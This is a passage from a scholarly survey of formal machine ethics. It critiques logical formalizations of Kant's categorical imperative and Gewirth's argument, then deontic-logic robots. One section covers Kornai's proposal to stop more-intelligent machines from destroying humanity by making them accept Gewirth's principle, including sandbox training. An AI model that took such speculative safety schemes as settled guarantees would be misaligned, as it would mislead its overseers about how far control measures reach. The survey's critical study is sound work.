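Kleingeld (2017), in *Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, reads Kant similarly. Kleingeld thinks the word "simultaneously", which most interpreters drop from the formula, is essential, because the formula asks whether I can will a maxim as my own and simultaneously will it as a universal law. The contradiction is then an ordinary one, like willing that I eat chocolate while willing that nobody does. Olson's test has the same two volitions, although Olson follows Korsgaard in picturing Karli as acting inside the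 universalized world.

### The false promise, line by line

The proof needs three background facts:

- B1: someone other than Karli wills to have travel money.
- B2: promising to repay someone causes the promiser to get travel money only if that person believes the promise.
- B3: people believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones.

It then goes as follows:

1. Assume Wills(karli, UL(M)).
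2. Given B1, UL(M) implies that someone makes a false promise. By R3, Karli wills that someone does.
3. By B3, if someone makes a false promise, nobody believes promises to repay. By R3, Karli wills that nobody believes them.
4. By B2, if nobody believes such promises, making one doesn't get anyone travel money. By R3, Karli wills that it doesn't.
5. Her promise to Jan is one of these promises, so Wills(karli, ¬Causes(F, T)).
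6. By R2, ¬Wills(karli, Causes(F, T)).
7. Now assume Wills(karli, M).
8. By R6, M implies Causes(F, T). By R3, Wills(karli, Causes(F, T)).
9. Lines 6 and 8 contradict each other, so M is impermissible.

No premise mentions right or wrong, and each step can be checked. The weak point is B3, which implies that if anyone anywhere makes a false promise, nobody believes any promise to repay. People have made false promises, yet promises to repay are still believed. Korsgaard claims only that people believe promises because promises are *normally* true, and she notes that practices survive some violations.

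B3 also makes the universal law unnecessary. By R5, M implies that Karli makes a false promise. By B3 and B2, her promise then doesn't get her the money, but by R6 it does. So M alone contradicts the background facts, and the proof doesn't need its first two lines. Kant objected that a false promise works only as an exception, but under B3 it doesn't work even as an exception.

Olson acknowledges, citing Powers, that promising survives occasional defeats, and plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most". Olson could then revise B3 so that people believe promises to repay only if most such promises are sincere. Karli's one lie would not stop people from believing them, so the result of the test would depend on the universal law.

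But B1 would also have to be stronger. One other person who wants travel money can't make most promises false, and neither can a million if many more people borrow for rent and repay their loans. Either most borrowers must want to travel, or lenders must be able to tell which ones do. Kant's maxim avoids this difficulty because it is about needing money for any purpose.

On Kleingeld's reading, Kant assumes that in a world where a maxim is universal law, everyone knows that it is, so trust is missing from the start rather than eroding gradually. Another way to repair B3 is therefore to assume that if everyone who wants travel money promises falsely, no lender believes a promise from anyone who wants it. This is a reasonable non-moral premise, but it leaves little for the logic to derive.

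Olson's next preprint, *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026), is about how AI agents can take people's norms into account in planning when the norms change. It doesn't take up the repairs discussed above.

### Murder for a job, and never helping

The murder proof uses Korsgaard's case of the job candidate. Karli's maxim is to murder Jan, the other candidate, in order to be hired over Jan and possess the job securely. The background facts include that murdering a rival secures the job only if nobody murders you, and that someone else wills to be hired over Karli. Jan's name occurs in the purpose this time, so it is generalized with "for every", and the universal law has everyone murder each person they will to be hired over. The person who wills to be hired over Karli therefore murders Karli. So Karli wills a world in which murdering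 Jan doesn't secure the job, and by R6 also wills that it does.

The proof needs the universal law here, since Karli's own crime doesn't make her a victim. But the proof depends on how one words her purpose. Suppose Karli murders Jan just to possess the job securely, without thinking of it as being hired *over* anyone. Jan's name now occurs only in the description of the act, so the universal law is that everyone who wills to possess a job securely murders somebody. It doesn't follow that anyone murders Karli, so the proof fails. It would be odd if a murder became permissible because the murderer thought less about her competitors. If Karli kills for revenge and wants only that Jan be dead, the premise about jobs doesn't help. This fits Korsgaard's admission that such killings are hard for the practical reading to handle.

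The third proof concerns Karli's maxim of never helping anyone, in order to have time for leisure. Olson assumes that everyone wills to have leisure and that nobody is alive unless someone else helps them. In the universalized world nobody helps anybody, so Karli wills that nobody help her, and hence that she not be alive. But her maxim includes willing leisure (R5), and willing anything requires being alive (R4), so by R3 she also wills to be alive. Willing both is a contradiction by R2.

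### Nobody can will what isn't already so

All three proofs apply R3 to facts about how things happen to be, and this has drastic results. Karli has no travel money yet, which is why she is considering the promise. So T is false, and one can argue like this:

1. ¬T.
2. T → ¬T, because a conditional is true whenever its first half is false.
3. Wills(karli, T) → Wills(karli, ¬T), by R3.
4. Wills(karli, T) → ¬Wills(karli, ¬T), by R2.
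5. So ¬Wills(karli, T).

Karli can't will to have the money because she doesn't have it. The same argument applies to any agent and any purpose not yet achieved, so nobody can will to change anything.

The test also makes every maxim with an unachieved purpose both impermissible and obligatory. A maxim implies that its purpose comes about (R5, R6 and R1), so anyone who wills the maxim also wills the purpose. If the purpose is still unachieved, a contradiction follows and the maxim is impermissible. Omitting the act for the same purpose is impermissible for the same reason, which makes the original maxim obligatory. Karli, for example, is both forbidden and obliged to make a false promise to get travel money.

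R3 is too broad in what it counts as an implication. "If Karli has the money, she doesn't have it" is true only because she happens to be broke, and an agent isn't committed to everything that happens to be true of her situation. Olson justifies R3 by saying that someone committed to a state of affairs is committed to whatever they know it entails, but having money doesn't entail being broke.

So R3 should apply only to laws: truths of logic, causal laws, and perhaps stable generalizations about people, such as B2. Ordinary modal logic has a similarly restricted rule, which leads from a proof of p to □p. Hakli and Negri (2010), in *Does the deduction theorem fail for modal logic?*, explain that when a proof uses assumptions, this rule may apply only to results that don't depend on them. Otherwise one could assume that it is raining and conclude that it necessarily is. Kleingeld also attributes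 to Kant the restricted principle that willing x involves willing y if one knows that x *necessarily and immediately* implies y.

The restriction blocks the argument about Karli's empty purse, but it also blocks parts of Olson's proofs. Those proofs use the facts that somebody else wants travel money, that Karli has a rival for the job, and that everyone wants leisure. None of these is a law, so one has to assume that they also hold in the world that Karli wills. Olson says that this world differs from Karli's own only in the universal law. Taken literally, that means Karli lacks money there too, and the contradiction returns. To avoid it, one has to hold other people's wish for money fixed but not Karli's poverty. That seems right, but none of the six rules supports it.

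### The surgeon

To show why purposes matter, Olson compares Karli the murderer, who cuts Jan with a knife, with Karli the surgeon, who cuts Jan, a willing patient, to save Jan's life. Olson says the surgeon's maxim is permissible because cutting a willing patient would still save lives in the universalized world.

Olson doesn't prove this, and a proof would be of a different kind from the other three. Deriving a contradiction shows that a maxim is impermissible, but showing that a maxim is permissible requires establishing that *no* derivation from the background facts reaches a contradiction. That usually takes a model, and Olson gives inference rules but leaves models to future work. (Also, no computer program can settle every question of this kind.) With R3 unrestricted, the surgeon's maxim is in fact provably impermissible, because Karli operates when Jan has not yet been saved.

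Restricting R3 does not end the trouble. Olson doesn't write the surgeon's maxim as a formula, but the obvious version is "cut into Jan, in order that Jan live". Jan's name occurs in the purpose, so it gets "for every", as it did in the murder case. The universal law is then

∀x∀y(Wills(x, y lives) → Does(x, cut(y)))

If the maxim were a universal law, everyone who wants a person to live would cut into that person, including Jan's parents and friends. It is a safe background fact that nobody survives this, so Karli's surgery would no longer save Jan, and the maxim fails. Calling the act "life-saving surgery" instead of "cutting" doesn't help, because Jan's parents and friends would still all operate. The maxim would need to say that the patient needs an operation and the agent is a surgeon, but Olson's maxims leave out such circumstances.

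The test can also permit too much. A machine can derive a contradiction only from facts it has, so one that knows nothing about trust would find no contradiction in the false promise. Olson's rule therefore permits a machine to do more when it knows less. Olson adds a default on which a maxim is impermissible if the machine can't prove it permissible. This doesn't help, because the rule makes a maxim permissible whenever no contradiction follows, and a machine without the relevant facts won't derive one.

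### Perfect and imperfect duties

Philosophers call Kant's strict duties, such as not making false promises, perfect, and those that allow latitude, such as helping others, imperfect. Olson tries to derive the distinction from the kind of contradiction a maxim produces:

- In a contradiction in conception, the agent wills both Causes(φ, ψ) and ¬Causes(φ, ψ), where φ and ψ are the maxim's own act and purpose. This gives a perfect duty never to do φ for the sake of ψ.
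- In a contradiction in the will, the agent wills both χ and ¬χ, where χ is something that all willing requires, such as being alive. This gives an imperfect duty to adopt χ as an end, and so sometimes, and to some extent, not to do φ for the sake of ψ.

Olson puts the false promise and the murder under the first heading and never helping under the second. But in ordinary logic, which FULL includes, everything follows from a contradiction. An impermissible maxim by definition leads to a contradiction, so both pairs of volitions follow from it. Every impermissible maxim therefore meets both definitions, and the logic can't separate the duties.

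One could try to fix this by leaving out R2, the rule that turns opposed volitions into a contradiction, and checking which opposed volitions the other rules produce. The false promise would then be a contradiction in conception, provided that "most" has replaced "nobody" in B3. Murder would still be a contradiction both in conception and in the will, since a murdered Karli isn't alive. Olson mentions that philosophers disagree about murder, and that Barbara Herman counts it as a contradiction in the will. Adding a rule that perfect duties take precedence would at least give the result Olson wants.

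Never helping is harder to classify. Olson assumes that everyone wills leisure, so by R4 everyone is alive, and by the other assumption everyone alive gets help. Under the universal law, nobody helps. These claims can't all be true, whatever Karli wills. Kant thought a world without help was possible, but Olson's premises rule it out. Olson also remarks that never helping would no longer be an effective means to leisure, which is characteristic of a contradiction in *conception*.

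The trouble comes from the premise that nobody is alive without help. Olson defends it in a footnote by pointing out that infants need feeding and sick people need doctors, at some times though not always. But the formula doesn't include times, and a healthy adult might live for years after everyone stopped helping.

Kleingeld's account of the same example needs no premise about survival. The ordinary egoist refuses to help others but wants their help when he needs it. If that wish is part of his maxim, he wills that others help him, and by willing the maxim as universal law he also wills that nobody help anyone. This argument could be written in Olson's logic with a different purpose. Kleingeld concedes that it doesn't apply to a person who refuses both to give help and to accept it. Such a person would also be a problem for Olson if people could survive without help.

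Bentzen and Lindner, who formalize Kant's principle against using people merely as means, find his arguments for these wider duties vaguer and harder to handle. In one of their examples, Bob can rescue Alice from drowning or refrain, and he may do either under their first two readings of treating someone as a means. Olson's logic at least rules out a policy of never helping.

### Helping others for the sake of leisure

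From the third proof Olson derives a positive duty, which the text states as Karli's having to help somebody. The formula is

Obl(For(∃x Does(karli, help(x)), karli has leisure))

According to this, Karli must help somebody *in order to have leisure*. The purpose remains because Olson's definition of obligation negates only the act. If Karli helps a neighbour out of kindness, she hasn't acted on the obligatory maxim. This is awkward for Olson, who criticizes other systems for failing to distinguish someone who cuts pollution out of duty from someone who does it for public relations.

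By R6, Karli can act on the obligatory maxim only if helping people gives her leisure, but helping usually takes leisure away. When it does, the maxim is impermissible, because she would will both that helping causes leisure and that it doesn't. So a maxim can be both obligatory and impermissible, which contradicts the axiom of standard deontic logic that whatever is obligatory is permitted. Pointless maxims can also be both. Neither carrying an umbrella nor leaving it at home will make Karli a millionaire, so doing either for that purpose is impermissible, and by the definition each is also obligatory.

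It would help to test first whether a maxim is consistent on its own, and to treat a clash with its universal law as a moral failure only if the maxim passes. The umbrella would then raise no moral question, and neither would the false promise until someone repaired B3.

For helping, the proof supports only the more modest conclusion that Karli may not adopt a policy of never helping anyone so that she can have leisure time. Even this depends on how many people share her purpose. Suppose she never helps anyone so that she can finish cataloguing her stamps. The universal law then stops only stamp cataloguers from helping, and plenty of other people can still look after Karli. The proof therefore doesn't rule out this policy, even though she helps her neighbours no more than she did under the first one.

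## Duties from agency itself: the Formula of Humanity and Gewirth's argument

Some derivations of duty start from what it is to act for a purpose and skip universalizing a maxim, the step that produces oddities like the stamp collector's exemption from helping. One uses Kant's Formula of Humanity, the second version of his categorical imperative, which requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. Another comes from the American philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued in *Reason and Morality* (1978) that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept that every agent has a right to freedom and well-being.

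### Means and ends in a causal model

Bentzen and Lindner read the Formula of Humanity as a rule about causes and effects: anyone whom an action uses as a means must also benefit from its goal. They describe each situation with a Kantian causal agency model, which has eight parts:

- A: the actions, of which the agent performs exactly one
- B: background conditions, such as an accident that has already happened
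- C: the possible consequences
- F: an equation for each consequence, giving the conditions under which it occurs
- G: the goals of each action
- P: the people who count morally, including the agent
- K: a list of which actions and consequences affect which people, positively or negatively
- W: the situations to consider, each of which settles the action and the background

One event causes another if both occur and the other would not have occurred without it. Counting the action itself as an event, the main definitions are:

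- An action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals affects the person positively and none affects the person negatively.
- On a narrow reading, an action treats a person as a means if it causes an event that affects the person, and that event causes one of the goals. The event can be the action itself.
- On a broad reading, it is enough that the action causes an event that affects the person.
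- An action is permissible if it treats as an end everyone whom it treats as a means.

The two readings differ over the well-known case of a runaway tram, in which pulling a lever saves five people by sending the tram towards one other person. That person's death doesn't help save the five, who would survive even if the victim escaped. Bentzen and Lindner conclude that the narrow reading permits pulling the lever, while the broad reading forbids it because the death affects the victim, who doesn't benefit from the goal. They think the narrow reading is closer to the everyday meaning of "using someone", but leave the choice of reading to whoever builds the model.

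Their model of the false promise is small enough to give in full. Bob borrows $100 from Alice, intending to keep it forever.

- A contains one action, *borrow*.
- C contains one consequence, *keep*: Bob keeps the money forever.
- F contains one equation, keep := borrow.
- G gives *keep* as the goal of *borrow*.
- P contains Alice and Bob.
- K marks both *borrow* and *keep* as positive for Bob and negative for Alice.

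There are no background conditions, and the only situation to consider is Bob borrowing. Borrowing affects Alice, and Bob would not keep the money without it, so he treats her as a means on either reading. His only goal affects her negatively, so he doesn't treat her as an end, and the action is impermissible. Bob also uses himself as a means, but he benefits from the goal.

This is much simpler than Olson's proof and needs no premise about what happens to trust, but the model doesn't represent Bob's promise or what Alice believed. With "win" in place of "borrow", the same model fits a fair card game in which Bob wins $100 from Alice, so playing for her money would also be impermissible. *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (2023) argues instead that Bob wrongs Alice by deceiving her, which forces her into a situation she hasn't consented to. On that account the card game is permissible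 because Alice agreed to the stakes, but Bentzen and Lindner's models have no way to represent consent.

### Flowers for Alice

The most surprising verdict concerns a kind act. Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy when she sees how thrilled Alice is. The equations are

alice_happy := give_flowers
celia_happy := alice_happy

Bob wants to give Alice flowers, but only because her happiness will make Celia happy. Being happy affects each woman positively. Alice's happiness affects Alice and brings about Bob's goal, so he treats her as a means. His goal, Celia's happiness, doesn't affect Alice, so he doesn't treat her as an end. He is therefore not permitted to give her the flowers, even though everybody gains and nobody loses. He would be permitted to if he made Alice's happiness one of his goals too.

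Bentzen and Lindner regard this as a distinctive property of the principle, since utilitarianism would permit the gift in either case. They accept that it makes the principle demanding. A passenger must include the taxi driver's earnings among her goals, and someone who fights off a murderer must also aim to keep the murderer out of jail. This seems to drop the word "merely" from Kant's formula. A passenger who pays the agreed fare uses the driver, but she does not seem to wrong him if she never thinks about his income.

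### Who counts as affected

Every verdict depends on K, a list the modeller fills in, and Bentzen and Lindner don't define what it is to affect someone. Each plus or minus in K is a judgement about what is good or bad for a person, unlike the non-moral background facts that every formal test needs.

In the suicide example, Bob is in terrible pain and wants to die. The modeller enters death as his goal and marks the act of suicide as affecting him, but doesn't mark death as affecting him, because a person who no longer exists can't benefit from anything. Bob therefore uses himself as a means and not as an end, so the suicide is impermissible. Amputating a leg to survive is permissible, because survival benefits him. If the modeller instead marks death as positive for Bob, since it ends the pain, the same definitions permit the suicide. The verdict on suicide thus depends on a single entry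 about whether death can be good or bad for the person who dies, which philosophers have argued about since antiquity.

Redescribing the case can also reverse the verdict against the false promise. Suppose "Bob keeps Alice's money" is split into two consequences, Bob's gaining $100 and Alice's losing it. Only the gain is a goal, and it is marked as affecting only Bob. Bob also spends a dollar of the money on a birthday card for Alice, and her pleasure at the card is another goal. One of his goals now benefits Alice and none harms her, so he counts as treating her as an end and may make the false promise. This description is obviously a cheat, but the definitions can't exclude it without a rule for deciding what affects whom.

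The equations leave room for similar choices. In the drowning example, where Bob may either rescue Alice or refrain, the equation is

drown := accident ∧ ¬rescue

Refraining doesn't count as a cause of the drowning here, because deleting it from the model doesn't add a rescue. Since Bob always does exactly one of the two things, one could just as well write

drown := accident ∧ refrain

This equation gives the same result in every situation the model allows. But Bob's refraining now causes Alice to drown, so on the broad reading he uses her as a means without treating her as an end, and he is not permitted to let her drown.

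Bentzen and Lindner derive the duty to rescue differently, by adding a "meritorious principle" that requires the agent to choose, among the permissible actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. Bob must then save Alice. But except when several actions benefit equally many people, this leaves him none of the latitude that Kant allowed. They also admit that they can't handle Kant's example of neglecting one's talents. If Bob could become a great artist but prefers to be lazy, both plans have goals that benefit him, and the model provides no basis for preferring art.

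The criticism that "affected" is informal is therefore fair, but it doesn't make the definitions useless. Bentzen and Lindner have implemented them in a Python library that checks what follows from a moral description people have already supplied. Someone who disputes a verdict can find the exact entry in the description that they disagree with.

### From my purposes to everyone's rights

Gewirth hoped to do without such a description. His Principle of Generic Consistency requires agents to respect their own rights to freedom and well-being and those of the people they affect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains that he calls these rights generic because they correspond to what successful action always requires. His examples of these requirements include life and mental equilibrium, without which nobody can act at all, and accurate information, without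 which people tend to fail.

The argument is in the first person:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose of my own.
2. I take that purpose to be good, at least in the sense that I value it enough to pursue it.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatever.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a claim right to them, which means that other people ought not to interfere with them.
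6. My only ground for claiming this right is that I am an agent with purposes. Every other agent has the same ground, so every agent has the same right.

Gewirth's method is to show what an agent must accept to avoid denying that she is an agent. He calls such claims dialectically necessary. The argument therefore shows only that every agent must *accept* that all agents have these rights, not that they actually have them. In *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld*, the legal philosopher Deryck Beyleveld, Gewirth's leading defender, lists as a further premise that a principle binds anyone who must accept it in this way.

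### The argument in Isabelle

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, encoded the argument in Isabelle/HOL using the dyadic deontic logic of Carmo and Jones, on which Singh also built. This logic gives each world a set of potential alternatives and, within that set, the alternatives that are still open. ◇ₚφ means that φ holds at some potential alternative, and ◇ₐφ means that it holds at some open one. An "ideal" obligation, Oᵢφ, requires φ to be obligatory given the potential alternatives and false in at least one of them, so nothing unavoidable is obligatory.

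Fuenmayor and Benzmüller add David Kaplan's logic of words like "I" and "now" to represent the first person. A context consists of a speaker and the speaker's world, and a sentence's meaning can vary with the context. "I am here now" is true whenever anyone says it, even though the speaker could have been somewhere else. Kaplan counts a sentence as valid if it is true in every context at that context's own world. They write □ᴰφ for this kind of validity and treat it as truth a priori, and it is their version of Gewirth's dialectical necessity.

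Gewirth's own premises are that people value the purposes they act on, that they value whatever they need for a purpose they value, and that everyone needs freedom and well-being for every purpose. With Good(a, φ) for "a values φ", FWB(a) for "a has freedom and well-being" and Agent(a) for "a acts on some purpose", Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to add or sharpen the following:

- Being an agent is essential to whoever is one: Agent(a) → □ᴰAgent(a). It follows that if someone is an agent from one person's point of view, they are an agent from everyone's.
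- Agents ought to seek what is necessarily good: ◇ₚφ → O(φ | □ᴰGood(a, φ)). If φ is possible, then φ is obligatory given that it is a priori good for a.
- Everyone could have freedom and well-being, and everyone could lack them: ◇ₚFWB(a) and ◇ₚ¬FWB(a).
- "Ought" implies "ought to be able": Oᵢφ → Oᵢ◇ₐφ. The familiar principle that "ought" implies "can" is already a theorem of the logic, but the proof needs this stronger one.
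- Somebody interferes with φ if and only if φ is not possible in any open alternative.

They define a claim right by the duties of others, so someone has a right to something if it ideally ought to be that nobody interferes with their having it. This definition follows Gewirth, though Beyleveld's version of the argument also yields rights to other people's help.

One half of the premise about interference strangely implies that if an earthquake makes someone's well-being impossible, some individual is interfering. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also had to assume that the premise holds at every world, not just at each speaker's own. With the weaker assumption, their tools could neither prove nor refute the conclusion.

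In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, the current version in Isabelle's public archive, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2026) keep these premises and prove two conclusions. The weak one is that each agent can truly say "I have a right to my freedom and well-being." The strong one is that each agent can truly say that every agent has this right. Gewirth needs the strong one to answer his critics, because an agent could accept the weak one and still claim rights only for himself.

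Isabelle's check shows that the conclusion follows from these premises in this logic. Nitpick also found a two-world model in which all the premises are true, so they are consistent. The check doesn't show that the premises are actually true or that they match what Gewirth meant. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019), the conference paper on the project, says that its aim isn't to defend Gewirth and that the work revealed and fixed some "(minor)" issues in his argument.

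### A premise that makes everything good

The premise about seeking the good is not a minor issue. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call it the weakest implicit premise they could find, because it applies only to things that are good a priori, which sounds like a high standard. But as they print it, the premise implies that *everything* possible meets that standard:

1. In Carmo and Jones's logic, φ can be obligatory given a condition only if φ and the condition are true together at some world.
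2. By the premise, any possible φ is obligatory given that φ is a priori good for a.
3. So, for any possible φ, there is a world at which it is true that φ is a priori good for a.
4. By its definition, □ᴰ has the same truth value at every world.
5. So every possible φ is a priori good for a, whoever a is.

In this logic, a conditional obligation implies that its condition is possible. Here the condition is possible only if it is true, so "if it is good, you ought to pursue it" implies that it is good, which the sentence doesn't suggest in everyday English.

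As a result, the proof doesn't need Gewirth's steps 1 to 4. Freedom and well-being are possible, so they are a priori good for everyone, whether or not anyone acts or needs anything. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's 2018 listing partly shows this. The line stating that I value some purpose for which I need freedom and well-being cites the premise about seeking the good and the logical condition in step 1, but not the assumption that I act on a purpose. The theorem mentions agents, but the proof would also establish the same right for an individual who never acted.

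The premises also prove that everyone has a claim right to be without freedom and well-being. Everyone could lack them, so lacking them is a priori good for everyone. By the steps that were supposed to lead to Gewirth's conclusion, it ought to be that everyone lacks them, and nobody ought to interfere with that. The consistency check couldn't reveal this problem, because Carmo and Jones's logic allows conflicting obligations.

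Fortunately, there is an easy repair. The premise should apply only to things that really are a priori good:

□ᴰGood(a, φ) ∧ ◇ₚφ → O(φ | □ᴰGood(a, φ))

The proof then has to go through Gewirth's steps. I act on a purpose, so I am an agent, and by the premise about essential agency I am an agent in every context. In every context, then, I value some purpose and need freedom and well-being for it. So my freedom and well-being are a priori good for me, and the rest of the proof is as before. The opposite right no longer follows. (In a model with one person and two worlds, one can let the person value only freedom and well-being, and make the world where the person has them the better one.)

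### Does needing something give one a right to it?

Even the repaired premise is controversial, because it leads from "I necessarily value this" to "this ought to be so". Good(a, φ) specifies the person for whom φ is good, but the obligation operator doesn't refer to anyone. The definition of a right then turns the obligation into a duty for everyone else. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe the obligation as instrumental, as when I ought to buy a ticket because I want to travel. But my wanting to travel doesn't oblige anyone else to let me have the last ticket.

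The standard objection to Gewirth's step 5, made by Kai Nielsen among others, is that it confuses "must" with "ought". Gewirth goes from "I must oppose interference" to "others ought not to interfere". Suppose two people are lost in the desert with one canteen. Each needs the water to achieve any purpose, so each must want it and must oppose the other's taking it. It doesn't follow that either ought to leave it for the other.

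Beyleveld replies that there is an "ought" from the beginning. If an agent, Agnes, wants something and needs X to get it, she ought to pursue X or give up her aim. Usually she can escape the demand by giving up the aim. But every aim requires freedom and well-being, so as long as she acts at all, she has to accept that she ought to defend them. Beyleveld thinks critics go wrong because Gewirth uses "prudential" in two senses. It can mean that Agnes's needs justify her claim to freedom and well-being, or that nobody has yet shown that she must treat another agent's claims like her own. A claim justified by her needs can still be extended to other agents later in the argument.

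That answers Nielsen's complaint as stated, but the "ought" still governs only Agnes's own conduct. To derive a right, Beyleveld introduces another agent, Brian, and supposes that Agnes must treat Brian's "I ought to defend my freedom and well-being" as governing her conduct just as her own does. She would then have a duty to defend Brian's freedom and well-being, and he would have a right against her. Beyleveld argues that this impartiality could have that effect only if Agnes's own "ought" already amounted to a right. This isn't convincing, because the supposition makes one person's "ought" govern another person's conduct, which is just what a right adds to a need, so the right may come entirely from the supposition.

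The last step has a similar gap, because Agnes can accept that she ought to defend her agency, and Brian that he ought to defend his, without either accepting a duty to both. Beyleveld calls the first kind of universalization distributive and the kind that gives each of them a duty to both collective, and he acknowledges that the argument needs the collective kind. In the desert, distributive universalization gives each traveller a reason to grab the canteen. Hooker and Kim face the same difficulty with the quiet side road.

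Andrew Chitty also objected that Agnes's first claim depends on prudence in a way that prevents it from being extended to others. Beyleveld and Bos defend the extension in *The Foundational Role of the Principal of Instrumental Reason in Gewirth's Argument*. But in *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights*, Beyleveld (2011) acknowledges "widespread scepticism" about Gewirth's claim and offers a less ambitious argument. It uses only the first stage, which concludes that Agnes ought to defend her own agency, and adds the premise that human beings are equal in dignity and rights. Anyone who accepts both must interpret human rights in line with Gewirth's principle. This argument is more plausible and may be enough for a designer who already believes in human rights. But the added premise is a moral one, so the principle no longer comes from agency alone.

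### Kornai's proposal to bind advanced AI

The computational linguist András Kornai wants to use Gewirth's argument to protect people from machines more intelligent than they are. In *Bounding the impact of AGI*, Kornai (2014) notes that some limits apply to any intelligence. For example, no machine, however powerful, can square the circle with ruler and compass. He argues that if Gewirth's principle were also a theorem, it would bind every machine that acts for purposes and can reason, whatever its other goals. He needs the principle only to keep such machines from destroying humanity, and doesn't expect it to supply a complete ethics.

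Kornai's comparison has a weakness. A theorem of geometry limits what a machine can *do*. Gewirth's principle would limit only what it can do without contradicting itself, and people contradict themselves all the time. Kornai knows this, and remarks that the pain of contradiction is "relatively mild". His proposal therefore requires several things besides a proof:

- The machine must recognise human beings as agents. Kornai worries that it might regard people much as people regard insects. The Isabelle premise about essential agency doesn't help, since it only spreads recognition from one point of view to all the others.
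- The machine must remain rational and not deceive itself. Kornai compares the danger to a person who thinks "I know I shouldn't, but" at every slice of cheesecake.
- Machines that accept the principle must have an advantage over those that don't. Kornai hopes for a further theorem, that no system of logic can prove more than a given one unless it also proves Gewirth's principle. Fitter machines would then accept the principle and restrain the others. Nobody has proved such a theorem, and he calls his own remarks on it speculative.

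In *Safety without alignment*, Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) treat Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's work as the formal proof Kornai had asked for, but say that much else remains a research plan. They propose to train systems in a sandbox where they can only run a theorem prover and output verified proofs. The tasks progress from understanding formulas through word problems and ordinary mathematics to moral reasoning. They expect safety to increase with capability, because a more rational system would see more clearly that it must respect others' rights. But a system that reasoned flawlessly from the printed premises would also conclude that people have a right to be without freedom and well-being. To avoid that conclusion, it would have to notice that a premise was wrong, and checking the proof would give it no reason to suspect this.

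In *Ultrafinitism and epistemic limitations*, lecture slides from April 2025, Kornai holds that a system becomes bound by Gewirth's principle when it declares that it can set its own goals and can reason. He adds that developers generally train current language models not to say that they can set their own goals. If the declaration were necessary, this training would be enough to exempt a model from the principle. But the first step of Gewirth's argument is "I act for a purpose," and a machine can act for a purpose without saying so.

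## Logic for checking a chosen moral code, not deriving one

A machine can use formal logic to reason about right and wrong even if its principles don't come from logic. Selmer Bringsjord's group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute has taken this approach for two decades. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposes that robots perform only actions that can be "proved ethically permissible in a human-selected deontic logic". People choose the moral code, and a theorem prover checks each action against it.

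The robot's knowledge then has three parts: the formalized code, general truths about things like time and events, and facts about its location, such as a hospital's floor plan. Bringsjord and colleagues express no preference between ethical theories. A hospital could mix them, with a utilitarian rule for doses of painkillers and a Kantian one for mercy killing. If the prover can't reach a verdict, the robot stops and consults its human overseers.

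### Two robots in intensive care

Standard deontic logic can express that something ought to be the case, but not whose job it is. Bringsjord and colleagues therefore use a logic of agency by the philosopher John Horty, in a version with axioms by Yuko Murakami. It has two main operators:

- Δ(a, P): agent a sees to it that P.
- ⊙(a, P): agent a ought to see to it that P.

*A Model for Regulating of Ethical Preferences in Machine Ethics*, by Baniasadi, Parent and colleagues, gives truth conditions for such operators. At any moment, an agent's options divide the possible worlds into groups, one for each choice. Δ(a, P) is true if P holds at every world in the group for the choice that agent a actually makes. Choice K beats choice L if no world in K is worse than any world in L, and at least one world in K is better than at least one world in L. ⊙(a, P) is true if P holds at every world of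 every unbeaten choice.

Suppose a robot can give a risky drug, with an outcome worth 10 or 0, or a standard drug, with an outcome worth 5. The best world is one where the risky drug works, so if only the best worlds are admissible, it ought to be that the robot gives the risky drug. But in Horty's logic the robot has no obligation to give it, because neither drug guarantees a better outcome than the other.

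Dyoub and colleagues object that deontic logics suit law-like codes but not theories that judge acts by their consequences. That objection seems too strong for this logic, whose "ought" depends on how good the outcomes are. But its definition of "ought" ignores probability, so the robot would have no obligation to give the risky drug even if it worked 99 times out of 100.

In the hospital example, robot r₁ looks after a patient on life support who is expected to recover. Robot r₂ looks after a patient in severe pain who needs a very expensive medicine. The first robot could end life support to obtain organs for five other people (*term*), and the second could delay the medicine to save money (*delay*). There are four candidate codes. (The letter O names a code here, not the obligation operator.)

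- J, a harsh utilitarian code: ⊙(r₁, term)
- J\*, which adds to J: ⊙(r₂, delay)
- O, closer to common sense: ⊙(r₂, ¬delay)
- O\*, which adds to O: ⊙(r₁, ¬term)

Bringsjord and colleagues also rank the outcomes, from +!! for the best to −!! for the worst:

| | r₂ gives the medicine | r₂ delays it |
|---|---|---|
| r₁ continues life support | +!! | − |
| r₁ ends life support | −! | −!! |

They then check whether each code provably leads to the best outcome, and only O\* does. Code O leaves r₁ free to end life support, J requires r₁ to end it, and J\* leads to the worst outcome.

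The proof for O\* needs a way to get from what the robots ought to do to what they do. Bringsjord and colleagues assume that robots meet their "stringent" obligations:

⊙(r, ⊙(r, P)) → Δ(r, P)

This premise amounts to assuming that the robots always do what they ought to do, although it appears to cover only especially serious duties. In Horty's logic, what an agent ought to do depends on the choices available at that moment, not on the one it makes. So if ⊙(r, P) is true at one world of the moment, it is true at all of them, and ⊙(r, ⊙(r, P)) follows, which makes every obligation stringent. The example therefore shows which code would guarantee the best outcome *if* the robots followed it. Engineers could try to make the premise true by building robots that carry out only proven actions, but they would have to verify separately that they had succeeded.

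The result also depends heavily on how the outcomes are ranked. Someone who cares only about the number of lives saved and the hospital's budget could put +!! in the bottom right corner, and the same search would then select J\*.

Stopping to ask for help isn't always neutral either. If r₂ suspends its activity while the overseers confer, the patient in pain goes without medicine, which O forbids.

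### Automating the doctrine of double effect

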